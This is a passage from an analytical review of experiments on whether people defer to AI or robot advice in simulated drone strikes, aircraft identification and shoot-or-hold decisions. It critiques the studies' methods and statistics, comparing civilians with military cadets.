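The confidence ratings support the same conclusion. Participants who switched had rated their first answer at 49 or 50 on average, against 66 or 67 among those who kept theirs, so they mostly gave up the answers they were least sure of. It is unclear what a rating of 50 meant, because nobody asked participants how they interpreted the scale. The paper prints the ratings with percentage signs, but the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident. A participant who meant that she had a 50 per cent chance of being right should switch to any adviser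 who is better than chance. If she instead gave 0 to a pure guess and 100 to certainty, a rating of 50 meant about a 75 per cent chance, and she should switch only to an adviser who is right more than three times in four.

The belief that the robot was competent was false but understandable. The researchers had introduced the robot as a partner that would give an independent assessment, and it turned towards the pictures as if it were looking at them. The task was to identify which of two symbols had been on a photograph a few seconds earlier. Most people would expect a machine with a camera to remember this almost perfectly, so assuming that the robot was right 80 per cent of the time was, if anything, cautious.

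Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants had evidence to the contrary. They argue that one might have expected people to disregard an agent that disagreed with them half the time, perhaps after concluding that it was faulty. This sounds reasonable, but twelve trials without feedback give participants very little evidence for judging whether the agent is faulty.

Suppose that a participant is right on 70 per cent of trials and wonders whether the robot is an 80-per-cent-accurate adviser or a coin. A coin would agree with her on half of the trials, and the good adviser on 62 per cent of them (56 per cent when both are right and 6 per cent when both are wrong). What she sees is six agreements and six disagreements. The evidence favours the coin by the ratio

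0.5¹² / (0.62⁶ × 0.38⁶) ≈ 1.4.

Odds of 1.4 to 1 are weak evidence. If she began 80 per cent sure that the robot was the good adviser, she should still be about 74 per cent sure at the end. Including the practice trial, in which the robot agreed with her, lowers the ratio to about 1.15 to 1. She would need nearly 80 trials, split evenly between agreement and disagreement, for the evidence to favour the coin by 10 to 1.

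The calculation treats all trials as equally hard, which probably understates what some participants could have learned. Disagreement is much more informative to someone who is sure of their answer. For a participant who was 95 per cent sure on every trial, the same six disagreements would favour the coin-flip explanation by about 8 to 1. Few participants can have been that sure, since average confidence was only about 55 and the researchers had picked the images to prevent certainty. The ratio over the 12 trials is only about 1.2 to 1 at the volunteers' average accuracy of 65 per cent.

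*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a paper on virtual-reality emergencies by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues from the same laboratory, defines overtrust as underestimating the harm that could follow from a robot's recommendation, the probability that the recommendation is faulty, or both. The drone-strike participants fit the second part of this definition. They believed that a robot giving random advice was competent, and "overtrust" is a fair word for that belief. A *propensity* to overtrust is a larger claim, because it implies that people tend to form such beliefs by themselves. These participants had the robot's own description of its abilities and no means of testing it.

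A less dramatic reading seems better supported and is still worrying. People who can't check a machine's advice, and who never learn whether it was right, will not notice that the machine is useless. An officer might well be in that position if a contractor has vouched for the software, the footage is poor and nobody confirms afterwards who was in the building. Requiring the officer's approval would then catch few of the software's errors, however conscientious the officer was. On this reading, urging people to be more sceptical would do little good, because they would need feedback or more information to check the advice against.

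Once the symbols vanished in the drone-strike task, participants could not tell which one a photograph had carried by looking at it again. This limits what the experiments can reveal about automation bias, because participants had no way to check for themselves instead of relying on the robot's advice. An officer looking at a possible rocket launcher can often zoom in, wait for the vehicle to move or ask another analyst. The experiments measured how people weigh a fading memory against a robot's advice. They can't show whether an officer would neglect to look again when that might help.

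### The comparisons that are missing

Holbrook and colleagues grant that uncertain people tend to change their minds when someone disagrees with them, but argue that the frequency with which their participants did so deserves attention. It is hard to call 58 or 67 per cent frequent without a comparison, and the most obvious one would be with a human partner, such as another student who claimed to have been watching the screen.

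Kahn and colleagues compared human and AI advisers. So did *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment in which participants identified aircraft. Some of its findings about which participants changed their answers applied to both kinds of adviser.

The researchers have a partial answer. Because perceived intelligence predicted reversals, they infer that participants were responding to the robot's competence and not just conforming or obeying an authority. But participants rated the robot after the trials, so someone who had given way five times may have called it intelligent to make sense of her own behaviour. The inference also supports the participants' case more than the researchers', because a sensible person would also defer to a human adviser in proportion to how competent the adviser seemed.

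Participants also never answered a second time without advice. Some people change their minds when asked the same question twice, especially about something they half remember. When the robot agreed with them, participants changed only 1 or 2 per cent of their answers, but this is a rough minimum for random second thoughts, because agreement is itself a reason to keep an answer. A neutral condition, in which the robot stayed silent and the question was repeated, would show how many of the reversals were due to the advice. Random second thoughts are unlikely to explain most of the reversals, because they would have to be remarkably common, but the share they do explain is unknown.

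Holbrook's laboratory built such a baseline into its virtual-reality study of a campus shooting. Some participants heard the robot announce an emergency and say it would power down, and then had to find their own way out. For the others, the robot recommended hiding and then tried to lead them past nearby exits towards the gunman. Before the shooting began, the robot had made two obvious navigation errors, so participants had seen that it was fallible. A similar baseline and obvious early errors by the AI would have made the drone-strike results easier to interpret.

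The paper's regressions show that participants in both experiments were less likely to abandon a correct first answer than an incorrect one. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a protective effect of having been right, but the main text also leaves out the two rates. If we assume that 72.1 per cent of the students' first answers on the disagreement trials were correct, as they were overall, the published averages imply that students gave up about 53 per cent of their correct answers and about 72 per cent of their incorrect ones. They evidently had some sense of which memories were unreliable.

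For comparison, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports the two rates separately. Participants with no experience of AI who read the system's written explanations switched in 73.3 per cent of cases where they had been right and it was wrong, and in 76.7 per cent of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. The students in the drone-strike experiment, who had no explanations, seem to have done noticeably better.

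The same calculation gives inconsistent results for the volunteers. If they had reversed 67.3 per cent of both correct and incorrect answers, their accuracy on disagreement trials would have dropped from 65 to about 45 per cent. If they had kept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, as the regression indicates, it would have dropped less. The paper reports a larger drop, to 41.3 per cent. For the figures to be consistent, first answers would need to have been right on at least 75 per cent of the disagreement trials, ten points above the overall average, which is implausible because the robot disagreed at random. The regression, unlike the simple averages, adjusts for differences between participants, which might explain part of the gap. One of the published numbers may also be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues have archived their data publicly, so anyone can recalculate the rates.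 Until someone does, it would be unwise to quote a figure for how often the volunteers abandoned correct answers.

This makes the volunteers' loss of accuracy, including the estimate of 53 per cent overall, less certain than the students'. It does not affect the main finding, because the reversal rate does not depend on the accuracy figures.

### Whether pretend killing was serious enough

Because the strikes were simulated, participants may not have taken the decisions seriously. A student earning course credit, for example, might agree with the robot just to finish sooner. Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants did take the task seriously, citing their written questionnaire responses, the students' comments in interviews afterwards, and participants' reluctance to abandon "ally" answers.

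Participants' reports that they took the task seriously are weak evidence that they did. In the online experiment, the researchers kept only people who reported taking it seriously, so the final sample was bound to report it. Participants in both experiments had also just seen pictures of children and bombed buildings and been urged to be serious. Few would then tell a researcher that they hadn't been. Psychologists call this a demand effect, in which participants behave as they think the experimenter wants.

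Participants' reluctance to abandon "ally" answers is better evidence because it appears in what they did. Someone clicking through to collect $4.50 would have no reason to treat the two symbols differently. Participants' first answers were also 65 to 72 per cent accurate on a hard memory task, which shows that most of them were paying attention. None of this can show how the same people would behave if a mistake would really kill someone. They might try harder to remember, or be more anxious to share the responsibility with a machine.

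The researchers lean towards the second possibility. They note that their task was demanding but not particularly stressful, and speculate that stress could make people more inclined to see a machine as a teammate and trust it. The crew of the Vincennes, under extreme stress, made the opposite error and overrode a system that was right. One incident is weak evidence about stress in general, but it is a reason not to assume that real combat would simply amplify the laboratory effect.

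Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model how militaries classify images or identify targets, and they write that it "bears no resemblance" to real threat-detection procedures. They used the drone story to create a sense of grave stakes. In UC Merced's *Study*, Holbrook describes the design as a way to test a broader question about trusting AI under uncertainty. He says the findings could also apply to police officers and paramedics and, to some degree, to buying a home.

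If, as this defence holds, the military setting was only there to make people care, then the experiments provide evidence about deference under uncertainty, and applying them to targeting requires further evidence. Yet the paper's discussion draws "disquieting implications" for military and police decisions, and cites reports that Israel was using AI to select people for bombing. Those implications would follow if officers were as uncertain as the participants, as poorly informed about the machine and as unable to check its advice. Some officers may well be, but the experiments can't show how many.

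The researchers also consider the reply that engineers should just make the AI more accurate. They accept it for narrow tasks in which machines clearly outperform people, but doubt it for judgments that depend on the meaning of a whole situation, partly because developers need to know which past identifications were right. If a military assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise, its records will make a bad system look good. This strong point also applies to human overseers, since an officer who relies on those records will overestimate the software too.

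The researchers suggest having people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. The experiments already did the first in part, since participants could study the returned photograph for as long as they liked and had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke. Participants still gave way most of the time when the robot disagreed, perhaps because the symbol was no longer visible and further thought could not recover it.

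Holbrook and colleagues call for more realistic tasks and for participants with relevant expertise, such as soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. One experiment that met both requests had the opposite result to theirs. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

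## Aircraft-identification experiments with the public and West Point cadets

Two aircraft-identification experiments include a human adviser, which the drone-strike experiments lacked. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the first in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. But the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides their training, and they were far better at recognising the aircraft.

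### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They can tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practise on five aircraft, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learn after each one whether they were right. This gives them some idea of how good they are at the task, which the drone-strike participants never had.

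Ten trials follow, each in four steps:

1. An aircraft appears. In the five easier trials, participants have 10 seconds and can see enough of all three features to work out the answer. In the five harder ones they have 7 seconds, and one feature is completely hidden.
2. The participant calls the aircraft friendly or enemy.
3. A "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gives its own identification. The adviser either "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or is still going through it.
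4. The screen repeats the participant's first answer and asks for a final one.

In about one trial in nine there is no advice. Participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stands.

The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, using equal numbers of right and wrong versions, so each adviser should have been right about half the time. The advice was therefore as useless as the robot's in the drone-strike experiments, and the extensively tested adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing.

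Participants identify aircraft but never fire at them, and they see no pictures of children or bombed buildings. The researchers treat calling a friendly aircraft an enemy as no worse than calling an enemy aircraft friendly. The results therefore apply to the identification step of the kill chain and provide little evidence about willingness to kill.

### The curve relating AI knowledge to reliance

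Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most. They argued that people who know nothing about a technology tend to be wary of it, while beginners overrate both the technology and their own understanding of it, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. They expected people who know a lot about AI to have learned when to check it.

To test this, they scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. Two-fifths of the score came from familiarity (having heard or read about AI), two-fifths from experience (programming, or knowingly using AI applications) and one-fifth from a two-question quiz. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 people got both questions right.

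The results roughly had the predicted shape. After adjusting for factors such as age, education and country, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports a 20 per cent probability of switching after AI advice for people with the lowest background scores. As scores increase, the probability rises to a peak of 25 per cent and then falls to 16 per cent. The paper describes this as algorithm aversion at the lowest scores, automation bias in the middle and something closer to calibrated reliance at the highest.

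The measurement doesn't fully support those labels. The curve counts every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a participant could score higher by accepting more good corrections. The researchers also fitted it only to trials with AI advice, so it can't show whether people with middling knowledge are more easily swayed by advice from any source. An appendix gives better evidence that knowledge helps, because it separates changes for the better from changes for the worse. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

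The evidence that reliance falls among the most knowledgeable people is also weaker than it looks. The published regression coefficients reproduce the 16 per cent only for a background score of 1, but the highest score listed in the summary statistics is 0.86. At 0.86 the same coefficients give about 20 per cent, the same as for people who know nothing. The coefficients also put the peak at a score of about 0.42, well above the average of 0.23, whereas the unadjusted averages peak near the middle of the sample and are already falling by 0.31. Reliance probably does rise and then fall with knowledge, but the data don't establish the score at which it starts to fall.

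### AI advisers against human ones

In the nine-country experiment, whether participants switched more often for an algorithm or a human analyst depended on how the adviser was described. They switched most for the human when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. If people deferred to machines in particular, they should have switched more often for an algorithm than for an analyst with the same description. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a half-trained person.

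Participants who had done well in practice were less easily swayed by an AI. Those who got all five practice aircraft right switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time for a tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing, while those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time for either. But a well-tested human analyst changed participants' answers about 24 per cent of the time, however well they had done in practice. People with reason to trust their own judgment seem to discount an AI's advice more readily than a human's.

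Among the cadets, it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a machine. Kahn and colleagues give switching rates of 6.5 per cent for AI advice and 6.1 per cent for human advice, a gap well within chance. What did matter was the testing. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one in testing. The matched civilians barely distinguished between them, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (These rates are hard to square with the same paper's summary tables, which put overall switching at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the civilians switched considerably more on either set of figures.)

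So participants in this task mostly deferred to advice in general, and only slightly more when it came from a machine. This is a useful correction to the drone-strike results, but it is incomplete because the researchers counted acceptance of wrong advice only when it came from the AI. The cadets may have followed mistaken analysts just as often as mistaken algorithms.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of "justified confidence", West Point's term for expectations that match a system's real accuracy. The cadets were sensible to give more weight to an adviser described as tested, so they did well by the strategy-graded standard, which asks what a person could reasonably expect of the advice. But their expectations didn't match the advisers' real accuracy, because the two kinds of adviser were equally bad and the "tested" label was misleading. An army that wanted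 its officers to resist faulty software would have to make sure that what it told them about the testing was true.

### Cadets against civilians

The cadets were all taking West Point's compulsory introductory course in international relations, so the researchers could reach students from every field. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. For comparison, of the 9,000 people surveyed in 2022, the researchers selected the 702 who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

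Kahn and colleagues thought officers might trust machines more than civilians do, because officers expect to fight at a speed that leaves little time for checking. They also thought officers might trust machines less readily, because officers have studied military technology and expect to depend on it in combat. They were more confident that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than civilians in either case.

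The study compared attitudes to AI before analysing errors. The cadets were keener on AI than the civilians and also more worried about it. Cadets agreed that AI is dangerous by a margin of 36 percentage points, compared with 16 among civilians. The two groups differed most clearly on whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Civilians agreed by a margin of 27 points, while cadets disagreed by 7. People who doubt that AI is more accurate will probably defer to it less often, whether or not it is right.

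The main results come from the easier trials with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer for themselves:

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, of all these trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
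| Did not switch to the AI's right answer, of all these trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The trial counts in the third row match the number of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a regression on wrong-advice trials only. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, the lower pair should be about half the higher one, and doubling 3.9 and 9.0 gives 7.8 and 18.0. The regression also adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex, but this barely changes the gap between cadets and civilians.

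Neither pair of figures shows how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is what an officer's superiors would want to know. The researchers define following advice as switching to it, so a participant who started with a wrong answer and kept it after the AI agreed counts as having rejected bad advice. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, cadets gave up roughly a tenth of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians gave up roughly a third.

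### The figure for rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than civilians, and that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Both conclusions are unreliable because of how the researchers counted.

The "aversion" rate could never have gone much above 50 per cent, because the AI's advice was right on only about half the trials. It reached 44 or 45 per cent because it includes nearly every trial on which the AI was right and the participant didn't change their answer. Among the cadets, at least, the first answer was already right on most of those trials. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received matching advice from the AI and confirmed the answer was counted as averse to algorithms. Perfect observers who never needed advice would have scored about 50 per cent, and so appeared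 more averse than either group. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer, but the larger problem is that it counts agreement with the AI as aversion.

The published counts allow a better, though rough, estimate. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had right advice. Subtracting the 229 on which they didn't switch leaves about 29 useful corrections. If cadets were wrong at first on 23 per cent of these trials, as they were during practice, they had about 59 mistakes to correct and accepted the AI's help on half of them. The same calculation for civilians gives 78 corrections out of about 380 mistakes, or a fifth. Civilians' first answers on the easier trials may have been better than their practice scores. If 65 per cent of those answers were right, the share rises to 28 per cent.

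On this estimate, the cadets were less averse to good advice than civilians, as the researchers had originally predicted. When advice contradicted them, cadets accepted it several times as often if it was right than if it was wrong, so they weren't simply stubborn. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures, because a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would move the cadets' figure from half to anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent. The researchers could quickly settle this from their exact counts.

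### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues write that West Point's training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that they cannot definitively prove it. In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that education and training can reduce some of the biases that come with AI advice. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) dropped most of this caution and reported the study as showing that training works. But the researchers didn't train anyone. They compared two groups that already differed, and several of those differences could also explain the gap in their results.

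The most obvious difference between the groups is skill at the task. During practice, the civilians identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two possible answers, even with no time limit and feedback after every aircraft. The cadets identified 77 per cent correctly, so they should have switched their answers less often even if both groups trusted the AI equally.

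The regression adjusts for practice scores, which had no detectable effect on following wrong advice. But a score out of five is a poor measure of skill. The civilians' scores vary only slightly more than coin flips would, and by a rough calculation only about a quarter of that variation reflects real differences in ability. Adjusting for the scores therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and the estimated effect of being at West Point will include the rest.

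Differences in attention may also explain part of the gap between the groups, since the cadets were answering a request from their own course director, while the civilians were members of commercial survey panels. A person clicking at random would appear to follow wrong advice on a quarter of the trials where the AI is wrong, because half of their first answers would be right and they would change half of those. If a fifth of the civilians clicked at random and the rest followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets, the civilians' overall rate would be about 12 per cent, which would account for about 3 of the 10 percentage points between the groups. Letting participants answer twice in the trials without advice could have revealed random clicking, but they answered only once, so there is no baseline for how often people change their answers unprompted.

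The surveys also took place three years apart, before and after chatbots such as ChatGPT became widespread. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison on three grounds. First, recognising an aircraft from its wings and tail doesn't require knowledge of technology, so the task is as hard as it was in 2022. Second, language models dominate conversation among elites, but it is less clear that much has changed for the average person, especially outside the United States. Third, even if people now know somewhat more about AI, most would still be at an early stage of learning about it, so a new survey should give similar results.

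The first of these is convincing. The second is about the average person, but the comparison group is people under 26 who have been to university, and they have probably taken up chatbots faster. Kahn and colleagues themselves say that some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure since 2022. The third is hard to assess because small increases in knowledge make the most difference on the early part of the curve. If anything, the curve implies that civilians surveyed in 2025 would have switched more often, which would have widened the gap.

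The curve also makes the claim about education harder to support. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues say this places the cadets further along the curve, towards accurate calibration. That fits the unadjusted averages from 2022, but the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet at the point of greatest reliance. (The comparison is inexact because they changed the index's weights for the later study.) Within the cadet study, background in AI had no detectable effect on following wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for it. So if something about West Point protects cadets, it doesn't seem to be the kind of AI knowledge the index measures. It might be training in making decisions under pressure, or the habit of studying identification guides.

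The cadets may instead have been careful observers before they arrived, since West Point admits applicants by competition. They were also 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and all attended a US academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The regression adjusts for sex but not for country. The cadets could easily be compared with only the American civilians in the existing data, although that would leave few civilians.

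The West Point cadets who took part may differ from the 55 per cent who didn't. They answered in May 2025, at the end of an academic year whose official theme was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Some may have guessed that the survey was meant to test whether they would accept bad advice from an algorithm, and adjusted their answers. The task had no stakes to outweigh such a demand effect.

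The cadet figure of 3.9 per cent rests on only 20 errors. Comparing it directly with the civilians' 9.0 per cent gives a p-value below 0.001, but this treats each trial as if it came from a different person. The regression accounts for repeated answers from the same people and gives weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.01. It estimates that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 40 per cent of the civilians', with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Cadets probably did follow wrong advice less often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

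Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the task can't detect errors of omission. A cadet who rarely accepts a false label might still miss an aircraft that the software never flagged.

Randomly assigning the training would best test the claim about it, for example by giving half of a cadet class the AI instruction before the experiment and half afterwards. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would be easier and would at least reduce the problem of selection. Kahn and colleagues propose extending the work to non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and mid-career officers. This would show whether the result holds for other groups, but not what causes it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

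The cadet study weakens one argument for using civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect civilians to differ from the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. Three years later, cadets who would soon be junior officers did much better than the public at the same task and changed their answers much less often, so the public's rates were a poor guide to the cadets', whatever caused the difference.

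### Earlier experiments with soldiers

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". That claim is true only on a narrow reading, because researchers had already tested soldiers with fallible identification aids.

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers detect and identify human targets in an immersive virtual environment, in simulated day and night. An automatic system highlighted some of the targets. It was more likely to detect hostile targets in one condition and friendly targets in another, so highlighting was an imperfect clue to a target's identity. The soldiers detected more targets with the system than without it, especially at night. They also adjusted how readily they called a highlighted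 target hostile or friendly to match the system's bias, but by less than would have been ideal.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an experiment with live ammunition that addressed the problem of wrong advice more directly. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles fitted with a combat identification system that was right either all the time or 60 per cent of the time. They wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees and had to decide quickly whether to engage targets that were either friendly or threatening.

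Neither of the older experiments used the phrase "AI adviser", recorded a judgment before the machine gave its signal, or compared soldiers with civilians. Kahn and colleagues can fairly claim to be early in doing these things, and their sample is much larger. But a reader who took the word "first" literally would overlook the older work. Its participants were serving soldiers, who are closer than military academy students to the people who would make lethal decisions.

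### Why fewer people gave way than in the drone-strike task

The aircraft experiments' rates of 4 and 9 per cent cannot be compared directly with those from the drone-strike experiments, where participants reversed 58 or 67 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed. The drone-strike figures count all reversals, for better or worse, and divide them by the number of disagreements. The aircraft figures count only switches to wrong answers and divide them by all the easier trials with AI advice, including the half on which the AI agreed with the participant.

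The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often people switched when they disagreed with their adviser. Adding the estimated useful corrections to the harmful switches gives a rate of about 19 per cent of disagreements with the AI for cadets on easier trials, and about 28 per cent for the matched civilians. For all 9,000 adults, across easier and harder trials and both kinds of adviser, the overall switching rate of 23 per cent implies that people switched in at most 46 per cent of disagreements. The difference between the tasks is therefore real, but much smaller than the headlines suggest.

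Part of what remains is probably due to the evidence available to participants. In the drone-strike task, participants had only their memory of a symbol to set against the robot's word. In the easier aircraft trials, they could match what they saw against a guide, so a first answer could rest on something firmer. (Kahn and colleagues don't say whether the aircraft was still on the screen when participants gave their final answers.)

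This also affects which errors each task can reveal. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow a machine without checking easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Participants in the drone-strike task had no such evidence to check once the symbol had gone, so deferring to the machine there fits neither form well. Someone who accepted a wrong label on an easier aircraft trial could have shown either form, depending on whether they had looked properly at the wings and tail.

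The harder aircraft trials partly test this explanation, because they hid one feature so that participants could no longer work out the answer. If seeing the evidence had kept people from switching, they should have switched much more often on these trials. In the nine-country experiment, switching rose by only about 3.5 percentage points, or at most 7 points as a share of disagreements. That increase is too small to explain the difference from the drone-strike task. It may understate the effect of evidence, though, because many of these participants seem to have been guessing even when they could see every feature.

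The advisers' introductions also differed. The drone-strike robot assured participants of its abilities, whereas half the aircraft advisers came with a warning that they were still in testing. Cadets switched their answers about half as often for those advisers as for the tested ones. The aircraft participants had also learned from practice how well they could do the task, and most of the cadets had learned that they were good at it.

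## Shoot-or-hold simulations on battlefield scenes

In an Australian study in August and September 2024, 81 officer cadets watched clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that seemed to come from AI. Half of those labels were wrong, but the labels made no significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. This roughly fits the idea that people resist wrong advice better when they can see the evidence clearly for themselves. But seeing the footage did not reliably prevent mistakes, since the cadets usually shot when the stranger was carrying a camera.

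### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested vision AI, which detects, tracks and labels objects in an image. The Australian Army funded the work and published it as Occasional Paper 42.

*The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for a pilot the team ran in 2023. Role players would act out scenes with weapons and protected symbols in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon, and vision AI would annotate the picture. An operator elsewhere would then press a disabled firing button or hold fire. The pilot suggested that labels had some influence on moral decisions, but the researchers wanted tighter control over other differences between scenes. So for the main study they filmed the scenes in advance and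 added the labels themselves, imitating a commercial product, Athena AI.

The researchers used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose an option in each of a series of situations whose features vary systematically. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes the probability of a particular choice.

Each cadet played a gunner who operated a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint and covered colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons, and that cadets could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothing emerged from a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Every combination appeared with a correct label, an incorrect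 label and no label, for a total of 24 clips. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds. Each cadet saw 12 of them in random order and clicked a mouse to shoot.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot someone who had a rifle or gun, or spared someone who had a camera or phone. The labels had no effect on the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for the labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 other cadets.

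### The camera that cadets took for a rifle

| | Clear footage (54 cadets) | Blurred footage (27 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, all clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Right decisions, correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Right decisions, incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Right decisions, no label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Person with the camera shot (estimated from the published model) | about 70% | about 85% |

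(The paper presents the label figures as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average out to the accuracy for all clips, so they must cover both series.)

The object the stranger carried mattered far more than the label. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40* tentatively concludes that cadets confused the long-lens camera with the rifle they had seen in other clips. The researchers deliberately chose an unusual camera because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in war. Cadets rarely made the same mistake with the phone when the footage was clear.

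Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret the results as showing that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. They write that with clear footage cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. That description is inconsistent with the results for the camera. The percentages fit the other published figures only if 96.1 per cent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9 per cent the share of decisions to shoot that were right. On that reading, cadets erred towards shooting. They shot nearly all the armed people, but also about 40 per cent of the unarmed ones, or about half of them when the footage was blurred.

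This makes the finding about labels more troubling. A correct label on the camera could have prevented many of the wrong shots, but cadets apparently made little use of it. The published models can't measure how little, because they use a single factor for a label's effect on the odds of a right decision, whatever the person in the clip is holding. A separate estimate for the camera clips would be more useful than the overall one, since cadets most needed help with those clips.

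### How small an effect the study could have detected

A statistically non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues do not report a power calculation, which would show how large an effect their study could reliably detect, but their figures are enough for a rough one.

The cadets never gave a first answer before seeing a label, so there are no reversals to count. Comparing correct with incorrect labels gives an equivalent measure. Suppose that a cadet would be right with probability p if she saw no label, and that she adopts a share H of the right advice that contradicts her and a share F of the wrong advice that does. Her accuracy is p + (1 − p)H with correct labels and p(1 − F) with incorrect ones, so the gap between them is

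(1 − p)H + pF.

If correct and incorrect labels are equally common, this gap is the share of disagreements in which she changes her answer to match the label. The calculation assumes that every label concerns whether the person is armed, and that she never changes her mind when the label agrees with her.

Over both rounds, cadets were right on 75.5 per cent of the clips with correct labels and 74.7 per cent of those with incorrect labels. They therefore deferred to the label in only about 1 per cent of disagreements. If the decisions are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the gap in accuracy is about −6 to +8 percentage points.

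This is good evidence against deference on the scale of the drone-strike experiments (58 and 67 per cent). Even the rate of about 19 per cent estimated for the West Point cadets looks unlikely here. But the study can't rule out a rate of 5 per cent, which could still matter to an army that labels thousands of objects a day. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting deference only if the true rate was at least about 10 per cent over both rounds, or about 17 per cent in the blurred round alone, where labels seemed most likely to matter.

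In the blurred clips with the rifle or camera, cadets did worse without a label than with one, even though half the labels were wrong. This is only a hint of an effect, because the estimate is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual cutoff of about 2. The paper reports the effect of clothing in the clear clips as significant, although that estimate is also only 1.8 times its standard error. If the effect of having a label is real, a label might help by drawing attention to the object, whatever its wording. Cadets might also have waited for a prompt that never came, which would be an error of omission. The design could distinguish between these explanations, because some armed people appeared without labels, but the published models don't separate missed rifles from mistaken shots at the camera.

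The paper's abstract concludes that some of the ethical unease about vision AI and some of the optimism are premature. That is a reasonable comment on how little evidence either side has. The further suggestion that such tools "may have no effect to speak of" in these circumstances is a little too strong for a study of 81 people.

### Whether a label is advice

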